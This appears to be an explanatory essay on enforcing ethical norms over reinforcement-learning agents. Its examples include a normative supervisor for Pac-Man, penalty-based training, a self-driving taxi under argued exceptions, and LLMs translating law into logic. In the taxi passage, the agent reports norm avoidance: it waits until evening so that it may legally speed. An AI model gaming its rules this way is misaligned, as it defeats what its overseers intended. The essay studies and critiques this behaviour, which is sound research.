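Knoks and Slavkovik favour designs that explain a verdict by citing reasons. Like Ross, they think a defeated reason can still matter afterwards, for example by explaining an apology. After pushing somebody, the bridge agent could cite Wait as a defeated reason, but it has no duty to apologise until a judge teaches it one. If the judge teaches it this duty while it is still rescuing the other person, the program will rank apologising above Rescue.

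## Pac-Man told not to eat ghosts: defeasible deontic logic over trained agents

The agents at the bridge and in the therapy example get their duties from a teacher's corrections. Another option is to leave a trained agent as it is and check each move against written norms before the agent makes it. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues presented such a checker, based on defeasible deontic logic, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) and tried it on the arcade game Pac-Man. They then tested it on many more games and norms in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022).

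Pac-Man moves through a maze and earns 10 points for each of 97 food pellets, plus 500 for eating them all. It loses a point for each step. Two ghosts wander at random, and Pac-Man loses the game if it runs into one. Eating a "power pellet" scares the ghosts for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The main norm is that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. Obeying it lowers the best possible score from 2,170 to 1,370, so the player has a strong incentive to break it.

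### From the maze to a move

Suppose that Pac-Man is on square (2,3) and a scared ghost is two squares to the north, on (2,5).

1. The program records three facts: where Pac-Man is, where the ghost is, and that the ghost is scared.
2. The ghost is one step from the square that Pac-Man would enter by moving north. A rule says that this counts as being in range to the north.
3. The ban, a defeasible rule without premises, implies that Pac-Man must not eat the ghost.
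4. Another rule says that if a scared ghost is in range to the north and Pac-Man must not eat it, Pac-Man must not move north.
5. The supervisor removes north from the list of moves, and the trained player chooses the most promising of the rest.

Neufeld and colleagues count any move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost as a violation, even though the ghost might wander off, in which case moving north would do no harm. They made the ban defeasible in case somebody wanted to add a conflicting norm later.

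### A thousand games

A player trained on 250 games without any norms learned to hunt scared ghosts. It then played 1,000 games under each set of norms.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | About 1,740 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | About 43 |
| Do not eat the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,344 | About 790, none of them blue |
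| Eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The simple ban prevented more than 97 per cent of the ghost-eating and hardly affected how often Pac-Man won. The stricter norms in the last two rows prevented the rest by stopping Pac-Man from scaring the ghosts. However, the areas around the power pellets contain food that Pac-Man needs to win, so under the last set of norms it could not win at all. The supervisor enforced the norms anyway, as one would expect of a strict duty.

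Pac-Man can still win while avoiding only the power pellets, but it lost most of the time. One reason is that the trained player doesn't account for the supervisor. It keeps trying to enter a forbidden square, and when that move is blocked, its second choice may be to stand still. It can then stay there until a ghost eats it.

### Between two ghosts

Almost all violations of the simple ban happened when Pac-Man was in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost on each side. Even standing still was forbidden there, because a ghost might walk into Pac-Man. Neufeld and colleagues prove that only one other kind of position makes compliance impossible, a dead end with a ghost at the entrance.

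When every move breaks a norm, the program assumes, for each move in turn, that Pac-Man ought to make it. It counts the rules that apply under this assumption, subtracts the number that the assumption defeats, and recommends the move with the highest result. If several moves tie, the trained player picks the one with the highest expected score. The method draws on Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicting commands in the Vedas and preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

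Choosing the least bad move does not lift the ban, because the program has already derived that every move is forbidden and that result still stands. The supervisor also saves a report of the violation. If Pac-Man had had a permissible move, it would not have been allowed to eat a ghost, however many points the ghost was worth.

When no permissible move is left, however, the ban becomes one consideration among others. The program scores each move by the number of rules it obeys minus the number it breaks. Every rule counts equally, so a ban on killing would weigh no more than a ban on littering. A move that breaks two rules and obeys four scores 2, while a move that breaks one and obeys one scores 0, so the program would recommend the move with more violations. A programmer could also double the weight of a ban by splitting it into two rules. These problems matter little with a single ban,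 but they would matter with a realistic list of duties.

The program's log can also be misleading. When the program compares the moves, the log marks the broken ban as "defeated", although nothing has created an exception to the ban. The violation report is the better place to check whether Pac-Man broke a duty.

A Kantian might object that a trapped Pac-Man breaks no duty, since it cannot do what the ban requires. One could reply, following Donagan, that it is trapped through its own fault because it ate a power pellet, but eating one isn't wrong under the simple ban.

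*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) treats violations more directly as penalties. It encodes the same Pac-Man norms as weak constraints. A program may violate these constraints, but each violation adds to a penalty that the program minimizes.

### What changes after the first ghost

Two further sets of norms permit Pac-Man to eat more ghosts once it has broken the ban. Under the first set, it may then eat any ghost for the rest of the game. In 1,000 games it broke the ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Under the second set, it may eat only ghosts of the same colour as the first one it ate, and it broke the ban 57 times and ate 68 ghosts.

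Both permissions are the reverse of a contrary-to-duty obligation, because breaking the duty removes that duty. This would be a serious flaw in a strict duty, since it rewards the first violation. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra points drew the player into more traps. This is plausible, but the player committed about 43 violations under the simple ban, and a difference of 12 or 14 could be chance.

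They also tried a genuine contrary-to-duty obligation, modelled on Forrester's gentle murderer: if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They checked it on one position from an earlier game where Pac-Man was trapped. Moving east or west would break two norms and standing still only one, so the supervisor recommended standing still, though it would still have reported a violation of the ban. This is how a secondary duty should work when a strict one is broken, but one position is a very small test.

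### A taxi that waits for the evening

The supervisor checks only one move ahead, so it can permit a move that leads into a trap. Later systems build the norms into training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) does this in a tiny maze with one ghost, where Pac-Man has a duty of "benevolence" and eating a person counts as violating it. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld 2024) develops such techniques further. According to Alcaraz, the resulting agent learns to estimate both the reward and the number of violations that will follow from each move. It puts avoiding violations first, though the designer may allow a set number of them.

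Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, adds a debate about exceptions. It replaces defeasible deontic logic with graphs of arguments that defeat one another. In the main example, a self-driving taxi must not speed, stop on the road or drive on the pavement. A model of the taxi company supplies arguments for exceptions, and a model of the police supplies arguments against them. For instance, a taxi may stop on the road unless there is a parking space nearby, and it may speed when running late unless it is in a city.

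Alcaraz trained the taxi for two million steps on a small grid. In the first test, it broke no norms and earned 77 of the 79 available points. In the second, waiting without a passenger carried no penalty, and the taxi earned the maximum of 140.5 points, again without breaking a norm. But it did so by waiting until evening, when a taxi with a passenger counts as late and may therefore speed.

This is norm avoidance, which is close to the self-serving exceptions that Kant complained about. A human example is someone who adopts a dog during a lockdown only because dog owners are allowed to go out for walks. Someone who wanted a dog anyway does nothing wrong by adopting one, although both people do the same thing.

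A reinforcement learner has no such intentions to examine, so Alcaraz looks at what else it could have done. The agent is responsible for defeating a norm if another move would have made the defeat less likely. One proposed agent first minimises violations, then minimises acts against norms it is responsible for defeating, and then maximises its reward. A more lenient version allows such acts if the agent defeated the norm while pursuing another legitimate goal. This distinguishes the two dog owners fairly well, provided that someone has specified which goals are legitimate.

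The company and the police can add defeaters to this system through their arguments, and ranking the two can settle disputes that the arguments leave open. An operator can also switch a norm on or off by hand, although Alcaraz suggests withholding this power for the most sensitive norms. Another part of the system learns exceptions from records of behaviour. This is risky for strict duties, because if enough drivers in the records speed home in the evening, the program may wrongly learn this habit as an exception.

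### The car that stays in the garage

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) replaces the supervisor with penalties. The player loses a fixed number of points for each violation during training, and a search over 100 combinations finds suitable penalties. The penalty it found for eating a ghost was 1,637 points.

Without norms, players in their smaller maze ate about 3,700 ghosts per 1,000 games. With the penalty, they ate about nine or five, depending on the learning method. The supervisor's player ate 20 to 43 in a larger maze, where ghosts are easier to avoid. Penalizing violations therefore led to fewer of them than enforcing the ban as a rule. But the penalty doesn't make the ban strict, because the reward for eating a ghost would outweigh it if the ghost were worth 2,000 points.

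Another test created a conflict by adding a more important norm that Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. Agents trained with the better of the two learning methods disobeyed this norm in less than 4 per cent of games. They ate about one ghost per game, and more than one in only 5.6 per cent of games. Pac-Man lost points for every further ghost, so the outranked ban still had an effect, which is a kind of residue but nothing like Ross's compunction.

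Neufeld and colleagues avoid giving any norm absolute priority. They imagine a self-driving car whose highest duty is to avoid collisions, and which never leaves the garage because any journey carries some risk. This is a good objection to always minimising the chance of a violation, but a strict duty need not require that. Kant, for example, did not think that the duty to preserve one's life forbids going to sea.

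*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) restricts an agent to strategies that meet a norm with a given probability, such as a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a pit. The agent looks for the one with the highest reward. The car could then leave the garage if the risk was low enough, but no reward could justify a higher risk. This seems to model a strict prohibition under uncertainty better than a penalty does.

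Someone still has to choose the probability, and Makarova and Abbas suggest basing it on how often a system's parts fail. They leave conflicts between norms to future work. Their underlying logic also defines what an agent ought to do by the acts with the highest expected value, which is far from Kant's view.

### When the facts are wrong

Neufeld and colleagues prove that whenever the supervisor finds permissible moves, those moves comply with the norms. The proof assumes that the program has the right facts. In one kind of accident they found, Pac-Man and the blue ghost enter a power pellet's square at the same moment. The ghost isn't scared when the supervisor checks the move, so no rule forbids moving there. The game then makes the ghost scared, and Pac-Man eats it.

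A strict ban would not have helped, because the rule that connects the ban to a particular move applies only if the ghost is already scared. The team added a rule that keeps Pac-Man away from such places when a ghost is near, and Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games. But they could write this rule only after learning from the reports what had gone wrong. In a later test of 1,000 games, a better-trained player ate no blue ghosts even without the rule. That is encouraging, but the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about three per 1,000 games.

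Outside a game, the program may get its facts from a camera. In the 2026 experiments, Neufeld and colleagues assumed that the program labels events correctly, and they warned that wrong labels would lead to missed or undeserved penalties. Even with correct labels, agents trained on images broke the ban on eating one colour of ghost about twice as often as agents given a list of features, because scared ghosts turn pale and look alike.

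A strict rule can therefore guarantee only that a machine's choices fit the facts it has recorded. Programmers can allow for errors by forbidding any action that might be a violation, but the resulting Pac-Man may never win. Factual errors are less of a problem for a ban on lying than for a ban on killing, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. A machine that is wrong about the world can still avoid asserting what it believes to be false.

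### Language models as translators

People wrote the Pac-Man norms by hand, which would take far too long for a whole legal code. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) compares language models, including reasoning models, at translating legal texts into defeasible deontic logic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) has a language model translate traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The model works through four stages:

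1. It identifies who does what, under which conditions, and whether the rule allows it.
2. It describes the scene in plain language and adds facts that the rule leaves implicit.
3. It turns the description into logical statements.
4. It writes the program.

In one example, the second stage explains that the line marking on the road makes it illegal to cross into the oncoming lane to overtake. Such additions can change how strict a rule is. The ban would cover too many roads if the model left out the line marking, and it would have an exception that isn't in the law if the model added "unless the road is clear". A person describing a maxim for Singh's system has the same power.

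In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), people check AI agents' translations of the European Union's data protection law. For defeasible deontic logic, such checks would have to include cases in which norms conflict. A translator has to decide whether the rule "no vehicle may cross this line" is strict or defeasible, and the choice affects the result only when another rule conflicts with this one, for example when an ambulance needs to get past.
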